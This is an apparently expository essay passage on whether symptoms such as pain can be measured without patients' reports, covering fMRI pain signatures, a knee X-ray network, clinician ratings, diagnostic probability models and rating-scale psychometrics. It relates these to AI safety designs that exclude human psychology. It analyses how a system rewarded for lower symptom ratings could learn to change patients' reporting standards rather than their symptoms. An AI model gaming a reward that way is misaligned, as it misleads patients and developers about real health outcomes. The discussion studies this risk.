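The American Thoracic Society defines breathlessness as "a subjective experience of breathing discomfort", made up of distinct sensations that vary in intensity. It might seem the easiest of these symptoms to assess by measurement alone, because doctors have long measured breathing accurately. They usually measure how much air a person can blow out in one second and the level of oxygen in the blood.

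In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, lung test results are only weakly related to how breathless patients feel. Koichi Nishimura and colleagues followed patients with the disease for five years and found in 2002 that patients' own reports of breathlessness predicted their survival better than the lung test did. The reports evidently contained information about the body that the test had missed, so the mismatch is not simply due to patients exaggerating or playing down their symptoms.

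Blood oxygen is no better as a substitute for reports of breathlessness. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors described patients with dangerously low oxygen who did not feel short of breath. This can happen partly because rising carbon dioxide stimulates breathing more strongly than falling oxygen does. Other people are very breathless with nearly normal oxygen. Amy Abernethy and colleagues gave 239 such patients with life-limiting illnesses either oxygen or ordinary air through a tube in the nose, and reported in 2010 that the oxygen gave no more relief than the air. Measuring blood oxygen is still very useful because doctors need to know when it is low, whether or not the patient feels it.

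### Brain scans for pain

Researchers have tried harder to find a measurement for pain than for nausea, fatigue or dizziness. The official definition describes pain as an experience, so the brain is the natural place to look. The best-known attempt is *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013). It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to scan 114 healthy volunteers in four studies.

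In the initial study, 20 people lay in the scanner while a device heated their left forearm to temperatures ranging from pleasantly warm to painful, and they rated each burst of heat. A computer then gave every small region of the brain a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum of activity came as close as possible to the ratings:

predicted pain = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the activity in region 1 and w₁ is the weight for that region. The list of weights is the "signature". To use it on someone new, a researcher multiplies the activity in each region of that person's brain by the region's weight and adds up the results. For people whose data were not used to set the weights, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.74 and were off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

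Wager and colleagues then tested the same weights on other people. In 33 new volunteers, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93 percent sensitivity and specificity, meaning it correctly classified 93 percent of the painful cases and 93 percent of the painless ones. Another 40 volunteers, who had recently been through a romantic breakup, looked at photographs of their former partners while in the scanner. Social rejection activates many of the same brain regions as painful heat, but the signature still distinguished the two with 85 percent sensitivity and 73 percent specificity. In the last study, the painkiller remifentanil cut the signature response to painful heat by 53 percent, whether or not people knew they were receiving it.

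These results are impressive, but they come from applying heat to the arms of healthy people and are much weaker evidence about illness. Wager and colleagues stated that doctors could not yet use the signature in the clinic, and warned that it could not rule out pain in someone whose brain processes pain in an unusual way. Thirteen years later, Fabregat-Cid, Escrivá-Matoses and De Andrés (2026), in *From Association to Prediction*, still describe the signature's ability to predict patients' pain as uncertain. Some evidence suggests that it detects treatment effects in patients. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* found a response to an anti-inflammatory drug in people with knee arthritis.

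Chronic pain is harder to measure because it comes and goes by itself, so researchers usually can't compare a burst of heat with a moment of no heat. The most detailed recent attempt is *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026). The team scanned two people with fibromyalgia over more than half a year, one in 23 sessions and the other in 28. In each session, the patient spent half an hour continuously moving a marker to show how much it hurt. The team trained a separate model for each patient to predict these ratings from brain activity, then tested it on sessions not used in training.

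The models' minute-by-minute predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.40 for one patient and 0.51 for the other, and averages over whole sessions correlated at 0.61 and 0.65. But neither model could predict the other patient's pain. The two models relied on different parts of the brain, and an existing signature of lasting pain, which some of the same researchers had built to work across people, failed on both patients. A third volunteer completed only 12 sessions, and decoding was poor. So a patient would have to spend many hours in a scanner reporting her pain before a model could measure it from her brain activity.

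It is not clear how general this problem is. *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, 2026) also found that brain signals track changes in one person's pain well but are less sensitive to differences between people. By contrast, *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined six sets of fMRI data on 1,046 people and found that brain responses to painful stimuli correlated with how sensitive people were to pain. The result held across laser heat, contact heat and mechanical pressure. The study's larger sample is a reason to give its result more weight. But measuring how strongly someone reacts to a laser is still quite different from measuring how much her back hurts today.

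The largest test, by Fillingim and colleagues, used blood tests, genetics and scans of brain and bone from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. These measures predicted diagnoses that often involve pain fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 for gout from blood tests and 0.87 for multiple sclerosis from brain scans. They predicted whether people said they had chronic pain in the back, knee or elsewhere little or no better than chance, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.62. Adding psychological and social information, such as mood, sleep and occupation, raised those AUCs to between 0.71 and 0.92.

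This result is awkward for a physiology-only system, because mood is what its developers would want to remove. It doesn't show that mood causes the pain. Fillingim and colleagues point out that such factors can be consequences of an illness as well as predictors of it, and people who answer one questionnaire negatively may answer the next the same way. Still, the biological data did not show who was in pain, even though they were far richer than most patients' records.

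Larsson and Eriksson (2026) think biological measures are unlikely to replace patients' reports of pain. In their editorial *Beyond Pain Scores*, they note that no single measure has reached routine use, but they are optimistic that doctors will soon use combinations of measures to choose treatments.

### Why the report remains the standard

Researchers built all the pain measures above by asking people how much it hurt and searching for a pattern that matched the answers. Cummings, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting pain location from resting-state brain fMRI*, did much the same with 275 patients who had chronic back pain, matching brain scans to drawings on which the patients had marked where they felt pain or numbness. The finished product could take only a scan as input, but its output would still be a prediction of what the patient would have reported.

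The only reason to trust a brain scan as a measure of pain is that it has usually agreed with patients' reports. This matters most when the two disagree. If the scan predicts a pain of 2 out of 10 and the patient says 8, the scan alone can't show whether she is exaggerating or is one of the people with an unusual brain whom Wager and colleagues warned about.

What a brain measure is trained to match also affects what it measures. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, researchers applied painful heat to healthy volunteers and recorded their faces. Existing brain signatures could not predict how much people grimaced. The researchers found a new pattern that could, and it hardly overlapped with the patterns for pain ratings. A developer who trained on faces to avoid relying on reports would therefore be measuring something different from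 reported pain.

A good reply to all this is that thermometers began the same way. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how people first trusted instruments for measuring heat because they roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later trusted them more than their own hands. A hand that has been in cold water finds lukewarm water hot, even though the water's temperature hasn't changed. People may one day trust a pain scanner over patients' reports in the same way. The scanner's output could already be steadier than any single rating, because random errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from thousands of ratings.

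The comparison with temperature seems to fail when the instrument is meant to replace the person's report. Scientists could check thermometers against each other and against regularities such as the boiling point of water, none of which depended on anyone's feeling warm. They also accepted that temperature and the feeling of warmth are different things. Pain researchers can make a similar distinction only by measuring nociception instead of pain. A perfect nociception meter would be valuable, but a patient who still hurt would not accept its reading as an answer to her complaint.

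A measurement would help most with people who cannot speak, but it is also hardest to check with them. Researchers have tried measuring pain in babies, as in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*. The accuracy of such a measurement depends on babies' brains responding to pain enough like the brains of the people who rated their pain.

### What reports taught a model about knees

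So far reports have served as the standard for measuring experience. They can also reveal something about the body that doctors had overlooked. The clearest example is a study of knee arthritis that Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, and four colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021.

In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report much more pain than white patients. Radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and most of the gap in pain remains among patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain must come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation. But the scale's inventors developed it in white British populations in the 1950s, and the X-rays could also have shown a source of pain that the scale didn't count.

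Pierson's team had X-rays from 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person had also filled in a questionnaire about pain during activities such as fully straightening the knee, and the answers gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100. The team trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 of these people, mainly to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray alone. The usual approach would have been to train it to reproduce the radiologists' grades.

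The radiologists' judgments still had a supporting role. During training, the network tried to make this quantity as small as possible:

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the pain score the patient reported, and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. Each Cⱼ is the radiologists' grade for one of 19 features, such as bony growths or narrowing of the joint, and Ĉⱼ is the network's prediction of that grade. λ sets the weight given to these features. Predicting them steered the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, while predicting the pain score remained the main goal.

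The team then tested the network on the other 1,295 people. They compared the gap in pain between groups before any adjustment with the gap that remained among people with the same severity on each measure.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at equal radiologists' grade | Gap at equal network score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
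| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network's score accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, so much of the extra pain seems to come from the knee.

Pierson's team checked whether the network had simply learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them. The network's score still predicted pain after they took race and income into account, and within each group it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did. The score is therefore unlikely to reflect race alone. It could still reflect both race and real damage, because other researchers have since shown that networks can identify a patient's race from several kinds of medical image.

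Among people who reported the same pain at the start, the odds of severe pain in the following years were about 1.5 times higher for each standard deviation worse in network score. To explain as much of the racial gap as it did, the network had to learn from the reports of Black patients, whose pain the old scale had missed. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large mixed groups.

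Patients with worse X-ray grades are more likely to be offered a knee replacement. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11 to 22 percent. Pierson's team call this part of the analysis speculative because they didn't observe how surgeons decide or whether these patients would benefit. They also don't know which features of the X-rays the network uses.

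The network is also a poor measure of how much a given person's knee hurts. It explained 16 percent of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10 percent for the radiologists' grade. A measure can explain much of a gap between groups while leaving most of the variation between individuals unexplained, because group differences are averages over many people.

Once trained, the study's network needs only an X-ray, so a doctor could use it as a physiology-only system, without any report from the patient. But developers could not have built it if a data filter had removed pain scores before training. They would have had to train on the radiologists' grades instead, and their system would have missed what those grades miss. The patients' reports were only numerical scores for a knee, with no diary or interview attached, which suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of reports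 from very simple ones.

### Clinicians' ratings as a substitute

Cancer trials have long relied on clinicians, rather than patients, to record side effects. The clinicians use a grading system from the US National Cancer Institute that ties grades to things they can check. For nausea, the lower grades depend on how much the patient is eating, so a patient who feels dreadful but forces down her meals may get a low grade.

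The oncologist Ethan Basch and colleagues compared these ratings with patients' own answers in a study published in 2006, in which 400 outpatients and their clinicians filled in matching questionnaires about the same visit. Their answers mostly agreed to within one grade. Agreement was better for vomiting and diarrhoea than for fatigue and breathlessness, as one would expect if clinicians are best at rating symptoms they can observe.

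Later work found larger gaps between patients' and clinicians' reports. In 2009, Basch and colleagues reported on 163 patients with lung cancer followed over time. Patients reported symptoms earlier and more often than their clinicians did, and their reports matched their everyday health more closely. The clinicians' ratings were better at predicting death and emergency admissions, which suggests that the clinicians were rating something slightly different, perhaps how ill the patient seemed overall.

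Massimo Di Maio and colleagues used three trials with 1,090 cancer patients to measure how often doctors failed to record six side effects, including nausea, loss of appetite and hair loss. When a patient reported one of them, the doctor had failed to record it 41 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the side effect. Even when patients said they had it "very much", doctors failed to record it 13 to 50 percent of the time. Hair loss is visible, so some of these omissions can't be explained by the symptom being something only the patient can feel. The doctors presumably saw the hair loss and didn't think it worth writing down.

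Clinicians' ratings probably don't keep psychology out of the data. To rate a patient's nausea, a clinician usually has to ask her about it, then decide how much to believe her and whether the nausea matters. The recorded rating combines their judgments without showing which part came from the patient.

Missing symptoms may also affect how long patients live. Basch and colleagues randomly assigned 766 patients with advanced cancer to usual care or to reporting 12 common symptoms through a website, which alerted nurses when a symptom became severe or got worse. In 2017 they reported that median survival was 31.2 months in the reporting group and 26.0 months under usual care. A larger trial by the same group later found no difference in survival, so the benefit may depend on the clinic and on what the nurses do with the alerts.

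## Using a report without modeling the person who makes it

If measurements cannot replace symptom reports, developers could keep the reports and have the system treat them as readings. A doctor can use a thermometer without knowing how it works, as long as high readings correlate with infection. A system might use "I feel sick" in the same way, learning only which diseases make that answer more likely. It would then use a report of a mental state without representing anyone's mind.

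### Diagnosis from coded findings

Diagnostic programs have worked like this for decades. INTERNIST-1 and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), both from the University of Pittsburgh, stored the findings that go with each disease in internal medicine. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) turned this store into a probability model called QMR-DT, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings, and 40,740 links from diseases to the findings they can cause. A symptom enters the model as a coded finding, a standard entry such as "nausea: present" without the patient's words. The model handles it exactly as it handles a high cholesterol level.

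Each link has a probability. The makers of QMR had graded from 1 to 5 how often patients with a disease have a given finding, and Shwe and colleagues asked one of them what the grades meant. Grade 1 became a probability of 0.025, grade 3 became 0.5 and grade 5 became 0.985. When a patient has several diseases, the model combines these numbers using the "noisy-OR" rule, which gives each disease its own independent chance of causing the symptom:

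P(symptom absent) = (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here q₁ is the probability that disease 1 would cause the symptom by itself, and there is one such term for each disease the patient has. The leak is the probability that the symptom appears anyway, because of a disease outside the model or for no medical reason.

Suppose vestibular migraine causes nausea with probability 0.5, a stomach infection causes it with probability 0.8, and the leak (the probability of nausea from any other cause) is 0.1. For a patient with both illnesses, the probability of no nausea is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, so she has a 91 percent chance of nausea. The chance is 55 percent with the migraine alone, 82 percent with the infection alone, and 10 percent with neither.

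To make a diagnosis, the system runs this calculation backwards, without any reference to a person feeling or saying anything. If 2 percent of patients have the migraine and 1 percent have the infection, a report of nausea raises the probability of migraine from 2 to about 9.5 percent. If a test then confirms the infection, the probability of migraine falls back to about 2.2 percent, because the infection already accounts for the nausea.

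Programs that used this kind of data could diagnose well. Shwe and colleagues cite one study in which INTERNIST-1 did about as well as hospital clinicians on difficult published cases, and another in which QMR did better than the ward team on challenging patients.

A more recent dataset, *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with one of 49 diseases that involve coughs, sore throats or trouble breathing. Software gave each patient an age, a sex and a disease, then drew symptoms at random using probabilities from a knowledge base that covers more than 20,000 medical papers. The record of one patient, a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, includes the sentence "I have chest pain even at rest" and a pain score of 7 out of 10, although no one felt or reported this pain.

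The knowledge base contains only the average pain score for each disease, age and sex. To add variety, the software picked a score at random within three points of the average, so a disease with an average of 5 produces scores from 2 to 8. Some of the variation in real patients' scores comes from how each person reports symptoms. Someone who gives high numbers for pain may well give high numbers for breathlessness. No patient in DDXPlus has reporting habits like that, so a system could not learn them from this dataset, which makes it well suited to developing a physiology-only system.

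Researchers still use the dataset. *CLIMB* (2026) combines its records to create synthetic patients with several diseases, and *H-DDx* (2025) uses 730 of its cases to score lists of possible diagnoses. One of the models that Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained identified the disease in 99 percent of test cases after about seven questions per patient. That is much better than anyone should expect in a clinic, because the team had discarded every synthetic patient whose disease an existing diagnostic program failed to list, and because synthetic patients never misunderstand a question.

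### People produce the codes

QMR-DT doesn't model the individual patient, but its probabilities reflect how patients report symptoms on average. The probability linking migraine to nausea combines the chance that migraine makes someone feel sick with the chance that the patient mentions it and a clinician writes it down. The leak covers everything else that leads people to report nausea, including worry and the expectation of feeling sick. Shwe and colleagues calculated leaks ranging from about 6 in 100 million, for findings such as a blood culture that grows the bacterium that causes tularaemia, to 0.153 for a fast heartbeat. They thought leaks might differ between a patient's history, the examination and laboratory tests, but had not checked. The leaks very likely do differ, because far more things can lead a person to report nausea than can make a blood culture grow a rare bacterium.

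Treating each patient as average causes errors when something other than disease affects several of one person's answers. QMR-DT assumes that findings are independent once the diseases are fixed. Suppose nausea, dizziness and fatigue are each four times as likely in people with a certain disease as in people without it. Three yes answers then multiply the odds of the disease by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the patient tends to say yes to everything, her three answers may be worth little more than one, but the system still multiplies the odds by 64.

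Shwe and colleagues describe the same problem with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. Two abnormal test results tend to occur together because both depend on how advanced the disease is. They suggest that a more accurate model would divide cirrhosis into mild and severe. For symptoms, the equivalent fix would be to add a variable for how readily the patient says yes. That would be a simple reporting model, a model of how a given person turns a felt state into a report.

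Someone also has to turn speech or writing into codes. Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and colleagues asked six physicians who knew QMR to enter nine published cases, then compared their entries with an expert's. On average, the physicians entered 59 percent of the findings the expert had marked as present and 30 percent of those marked as absent. They all worked from the same printed pages, so a patient's vagueness or forgetfulness can't explain why their entries differed from the expert's.

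Sometimes the right code doesn't exist. When Middleton, Shwe and colleagues tested QMR-DT in a companion paper, they could record that a patient had no heart murmur only by marking more than 40 kinds of murmur as absent. Instead, they marked only one common kind as absent.

Codes can also be almost unrelated to what patients report. *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test* (Calanzani, Pannebakker and colleagues, 2022) compared 310 English patients' questionnaires with the symptoms their general practitioners (GPs) had entered when ordering a test for hidden blood in the stool. Patients reported a median of five symptoms and GPs recorded a median of one. GPs recorded fatigue for 20 of the 178 patients who reported it and 15 of the 132 who did not, about 11 percent of each group, so the code did not indicate whether a patient had reported fatigue.

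The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPs. They filled in the form to order a test, so they may have entered only the symptom that justified it. Patients also typically returned their questionnaires about six weeks after the laboratory processed the request. But a system trained on these forms would still learn partly about fatigue and partly about what GPs think a laboratory needs to know.

With a questionnaire, the patient has to do the interpreting instead of the clinician. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* compared clinicians' records with computer interviews of the same patients with chest pain. The records mentioned sweating for 23 patients and the interviews for 106, with only 14 patients in both groups. The computer asked nearly everyone about sweating, which probably explains much of the gap, but each patient still had to decide whether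 clammy hands counted.

People also influence which findings enter a record. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) points out that a fully examined patient in QMR-DT should have at least ten times as many absent findings as present ones, yet written cases usually contain similar numbers of each. Patients mention what is wrong with them, and doctors mostly write down what seems relevant. QMR-DT does not model this selection and treats an unmentioned finding as unknown.

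A code's format also does not guarantee that the code describes the body. Columbia University's *Disease-Symptom Knowledge Database*, which software compiled from a New York hospital's discharge summaries, lists "worry" and "feeling hopeless" in the same format as "nausea" and "dizziness".

So with coding, a clinician or a patient still has to interpret speech, but does so before the system receives anything. Developers may want exactly this, since people would do the psychology and the system would receive only the results. This works for QMR-DT because its designers fixed the structure by hand and left no place in it for a model of a person. A large neural network has no such restriction. If doctors tend to code fatigue differently in patients they consider anxious, a network could learn the pattern from millions of coded records without receiving a patient's words.

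### Why two people can rate the same pain differently

Two working thermometers in the same glass of water should agree. Two people with the same pain might not, because one of them calls it "moderate" and the other calls it "mild". Researchers who design symptom questionnaires often use the graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969:

P(rating at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

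θ is how severe the symptom is. Its scale usually has 0 as the average in some reference group and 1 as one standard deviation above it. bₖ is a threshold, the severity at which someone is as likely to give a rating of k or higher as to give a lower one. a is how sharply the answers change around the threshold.

Take two people whose pain has a severity of θ = 0.5, and let a = 2. One has a threshold of 0 for calling pain at least moderate, so the probability that she does so is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The other has a threshold of 1, which gives 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. If their thresholds for "mild" are one unit lower and their thresholds for "severe" one unit higher, their answers about the same pain have these probabilities:

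| Answer | Threshold for "moderate" at 0 | Threshold for "moderate" at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 27% |
| Mild | 22% | 46% |
| Moderate | 46% | 22% |
| Severe | 27% | 5% |

The person with the higher threshold would answer like the other one only if her pain rose to 1.5, a full standard deviation worse.

Researchers usually assign thresholds to questions and assume that everyone shares them. *Calibration and Validation of the Dutch-Flemish PROMIS Pain Interference Item Bank* did this with 40 questions about how much pain interferes with daily life, using answers from 1,085 Dutch patients with chronic pain. PROMIS is a widely used American set of health questionnaires. The thresholds ranged from −3.04 to 3.44, so the questions covered slight to extreme interference. With shared thresholds, people differ only in θ, so in the model any two people with the same θ have the same probability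 of giving each answer.

Researchers check this assumption by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when people in different groups have the same severity but tend to answer a particular question differently. *Psychometrics of three Swedish physical pediatric item banks* used a common test that fits the model once with the same thresholds for both groups and once with separate thresholds, then compares the two fits. The Dutch team compared Dutch speakers with English speakers and found differential item functioning in only two of the 40 questions.

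That result supports the thermometer comparison, but a German study of the same 40 questions was less favourable. *Measuring PROMIS pain interference in German patients with chronic conditions* found that a model with a single θ did not fit the answers of 660 patients acceptably, but a model with additional factors did. The questions may therefore measure several quantities rather than one, as a thermometer does.

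The test for differential item functioning can find a question that behaves differently from the others, but it can't find a group that rates everything low, because answers depend only on the difference θ − bₖ. If everyone in a group has the same pain as people elsewhere but a threshold half a unit higher on every question, their answers will be exactly what the model predicts for people with half a unit less pain.

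Researchers need information from outside the ratings to separate the two possibilities. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people should also rate short descriptions of imaginary people. If two patients read about the same man with back pain and one calls it severe while the other calls it mild, they probably use the scale differently. This helps only if both patients imagine the same man. It also requires data on how each patient judges other people, which seems inconsistent with designing a system to exclude knowledge of human judgment.

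A person's threshold can also change over time. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described response shift, in which people's ratings of themselves change meaning because their standards, priorities or idea of what they are rating has changed. Someone who has been through chemotherapy may no longer call ordinary tiredness "severe". Researchers often measure response shift by asking patients after treatment to rate again how they were before it, then comparing the new rating with the original. In 2006 Schwartz and colleagues combined studies of response shift and found an average shift of 0.32 standard deviations for fatigue and 0.08 for pain.

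These effects are small, and the true ones may be smaller. The averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random error inflates them, and patients may misremember how tired they were. Even so, the figure for fatigue is large enough to matter in a drug trial, where the drug's benefit may be no bigger.

Suppose a patient's pain stays at 0.5 while her threshold for "moderate" rises from 0 to 1. Her chance of reporting at least moderate pain falls from 73 to 27 percent, just as it would if a treatment had lowered her pain by one standard deviation. A system that developers reward for lower ratings can therefore succeed by reducing pain or by raising thresholds, and it can raise thresholds without representing them. If a drug or piece of advice makes people less likely to call the same feeling severe, training will favour it.

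This is probably the most serious problem with the thermometer approach, because keeping psychology out of a system was meant to make patients' reports a more trustworthy check on it. Some patients would be glad to mind their symptoms less. But developers who wanted a system to treat the body would struggle to notice that it was changing patients' standards instead, unless they had their own reporting model.

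### Calibration or psychology

The obvious remedy is to give each patient her own threshold. A cook whose kitchen scale reads 20 grams heavy can subtract 20 grams without knowing why the scale is off. A patient's threshold is likewise just a number, which doesn't represent her beliefs or wishes or explain why she answers as she does. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is allowed to use a certain class of crude models of people, and one number per patient is about as crude as a model can be.

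But the number describes how a person judges her own state, and Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about models of human judgment. Unlike the reading on a kitchen scale, the number is also likely to depend on who is asking. A man might call his back pain severe to a surgeon with a long waiting list and mild to his employer. To predict both answers, a system would need some idea of what he wants and what he expects each listener to do.

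Subtracting a threshold seems to be only calibration as long as the threshold is constant. Once the system learns how the threshold varies with the listener, the wording of the question or what the patient stands to gain, it is modeling the patient's psychology, and it could choose the wording that produces a particular answer. Engineers could enforce this distinction in the graded response model, where they can inspect every number, but a neural network might learn the same dependence without storing it anywhere they would think to look.

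Thresholds for whole groups need less data, but they can hide real differences in symptoms. In Pierson's study of knees, Black patients reported more pain than white patients with the same X-ray grade. A developer could have adjusted for this by giving Black patients a lower threshold for reporting pain. That would have treated the extra pain as a difference in reporting, although much of it seems to have come from the knee, and the developer could not have detected the mistake from the ratings alone.

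### Storing the statement instead of the symptom

Developers could also record that a patient made a report without taking a position on whether the report is true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar method for studying consciousness, most fully in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), and called it heterophenomenology. A researcher records the sounds a person makes and the buttons she presses, then transcribes them. The researcher treats the transcript as an expression of the person's beliefs about her experience and uses it to describe how things seem to her, much as a reader can work out what is true in a novel without thinking that it really happened. The researcher then looks for the causes of those beliefs, which may turn out to be true or false.

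Dennett's method assumes that the person has beliefs, although its neutrality about whether anyone is really in pain might sound ideal for a physiology-only system. To get from noises to beliefs, the researcher has to treat the person as a rational agent with something to say. The basic data are therefore beliefs, which developers would most like to exclude. QMR-DT does the reverse, since "nausea: present" accepts the report as true and leaves out the person who made it. A developer who wanted to avoid both attributing beliefs and accepting the report as true would have to record only the response itself, with an entry such as "pressed 7".

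The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that the basic data are people's experiences, not just their judgments about them. Dennett replied that if someone's experience includes anything beyond what she believes about it, she has no more access to that extra part than the researcher does. This answer is reasonable in a laboratory but less satisfying in a clinic, where the doctor wants to relieve the patient's nausea, not just her belief that she has it.

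Alvin Goldman raised the more practical objection that scientists do not stay neutral. Researchers who study blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see, believe what these patients say. Medicine seems to depend on the same kind of trust. If doctors stayed strictly neutral, a successful trial of an anti-sickness drug would show only that patients had come to believe they felt less sick. Doctors can record a report neutrally, but someone eventually has to decide whether to believe the patient.

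AI safety researchers have a proposal that resembles Dennett's. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is building a system called the Scientist AI, which is meant to make predictions without having goals. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a step called contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that claims come with their sources. "Newton has an apple" becomes "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The rewritten sentence can be true even if Newton had no apple, and the system infers from all the evidence whether he had one.

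In a medical record, "it hurts" would become "the patient said it hurts". This is more accurate, and it fits the graded response model. The rating is a fact anyone can check, while the severity θ is a hidden quantity the system estimates. But estimating θ also requires a threshold, which is a property of the patient. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge this effect, writing that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, contextualized data would "sharpen the trained model's understanding of the people who claim so."

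LawZero can accept that result because it wants the Scientist AI to model human behavior. The Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because it has no goals, and users would not be able to ask it how people behave. A physiology-only system's safety depends only on its ignorance of human behavior, so the same step would make its data more accurate but the system less safe.

It is also unclear which symptom reports would need rewriting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out the theory behind the Scientist AI, counts "observations from medical studies" as scientific data that can train the system's factual mode directly. A blood pressure reading clearly qualifies. A nausea score from a drug trial is also an observation from a medical study, but it records what a patient said.

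Developers might name the question as the source instead of the patient, with an entry such as "question 4, answer 6". That would accurately record where the number came from and give the system no speaker to study. But if the woman with dizziness answers 6 in March and 3 in June, the system can tell that something has changed only if it can link the two answers. It would then have a series of statements by one person, from which it could start to learn how she answers questions.

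## Sensations, emotions and beliefs as different kinds of psychological content

A patient's nausea is very different from her plan to hide it from her employer, and the reasons for excluding psychological content from a system may apply much more to the plan than to the nausea. Under one of the three conflicting claims, that a physiology-only system excludes mental-state content, developers would have to keep or remove both together.

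### Four kinds of content

Sensations are felt bodily states. A doctor might write that the woman with dizziness "feels sick for about an hour after getting up." The nausea has a strength, a beginning and an end, and she can feel it no matter what she thinks is causing it.

Emotions are usually about something, as in "She is frightened of the next scan." Propositional attitudes are states such as beliefs and desires, whose content fits into a that-clause, as in "She believes that she has a brain tumour." Unlike a sensation such as nausea, a belief can be false.

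Social knowledge is knowledge of how people influence one another, such as "She will probably take the tablets if her sister suggests it." This describes what would change her mind rather than what she feels or thinks now, and a system could apply the same lesson to other patients.

Sensations, emotions and beliefs often occur together. A patient who is frightened of a scan usually believes that it might show something bad. A patient who says "it's the same pain my father had before he died" reports a sensation, a belief and probably a fear in one sentence. To keep only the sensation, developers would have to separate it from the rest of what the patient said.

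### How people and brains divide mental life

Ordinary people seem to separate bodily feelings from much of the rest of mental life. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) asked 405 American adults to rate either a beetle or a robot on 40 mental capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). Differences between participants' ratings show which capacities people group together. For example, if those who say a beetle can feel pain also tend to say it can get hungry, but are no more likely to say it can feel guilt, then they group pain with hunger and not with guilt.

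Weisman and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding answers that rise and fall together, and named the three resulting groups body, heart and mind. In the table, a number near 1 means that ratings of a capacity closely followed that group, and a number near 0 means they did not.

| Capacity | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Experiencing pain | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
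| Feeling tired | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Experiencing fear | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Experiencing pleasure | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Having desires | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Feeling nauseated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Feeling depressed | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Holding beliefs | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Remembering things | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Participants associated pain, tiredness and nausea mainly with the body, which would suit a developer who wanted to keep sensations. The other results fit the four kinds less well, because participants also associated fear and desire with the body, and belief with the heart, alongside guilt and embarrassment. Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took "beliefs" to mean personal or moral convictions. Even so, a developer who kept everything people regard as bodily would keep fear and desire, and desires are among the first things a manipulator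 would want to know.

Three further studies produced the same three groups. In one, 431 people each rated one of 21 things, from a stapler to an adult human. But all participants were American online workers, and their ratings show which capacities people attribute together, not what those capacities are. The grouping also depends on how people are asked. In 2007, Heather Gray and colleagues had people compare pairs of characters, such as a robot and a baby, on one capacity at a time. They found only two groups, with pain and embarrassment in the same one. Weisman and colleagues repeated that study and got the same result.

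Emotion seems to be the least stable category. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* examined how American adults think about the minds of babies and children. Bodily sensation and cognition were again clearly distinct, but emotions split into two groups, one for social connection (such as love and humour) and one for negative feelings (such as distress and frustration).

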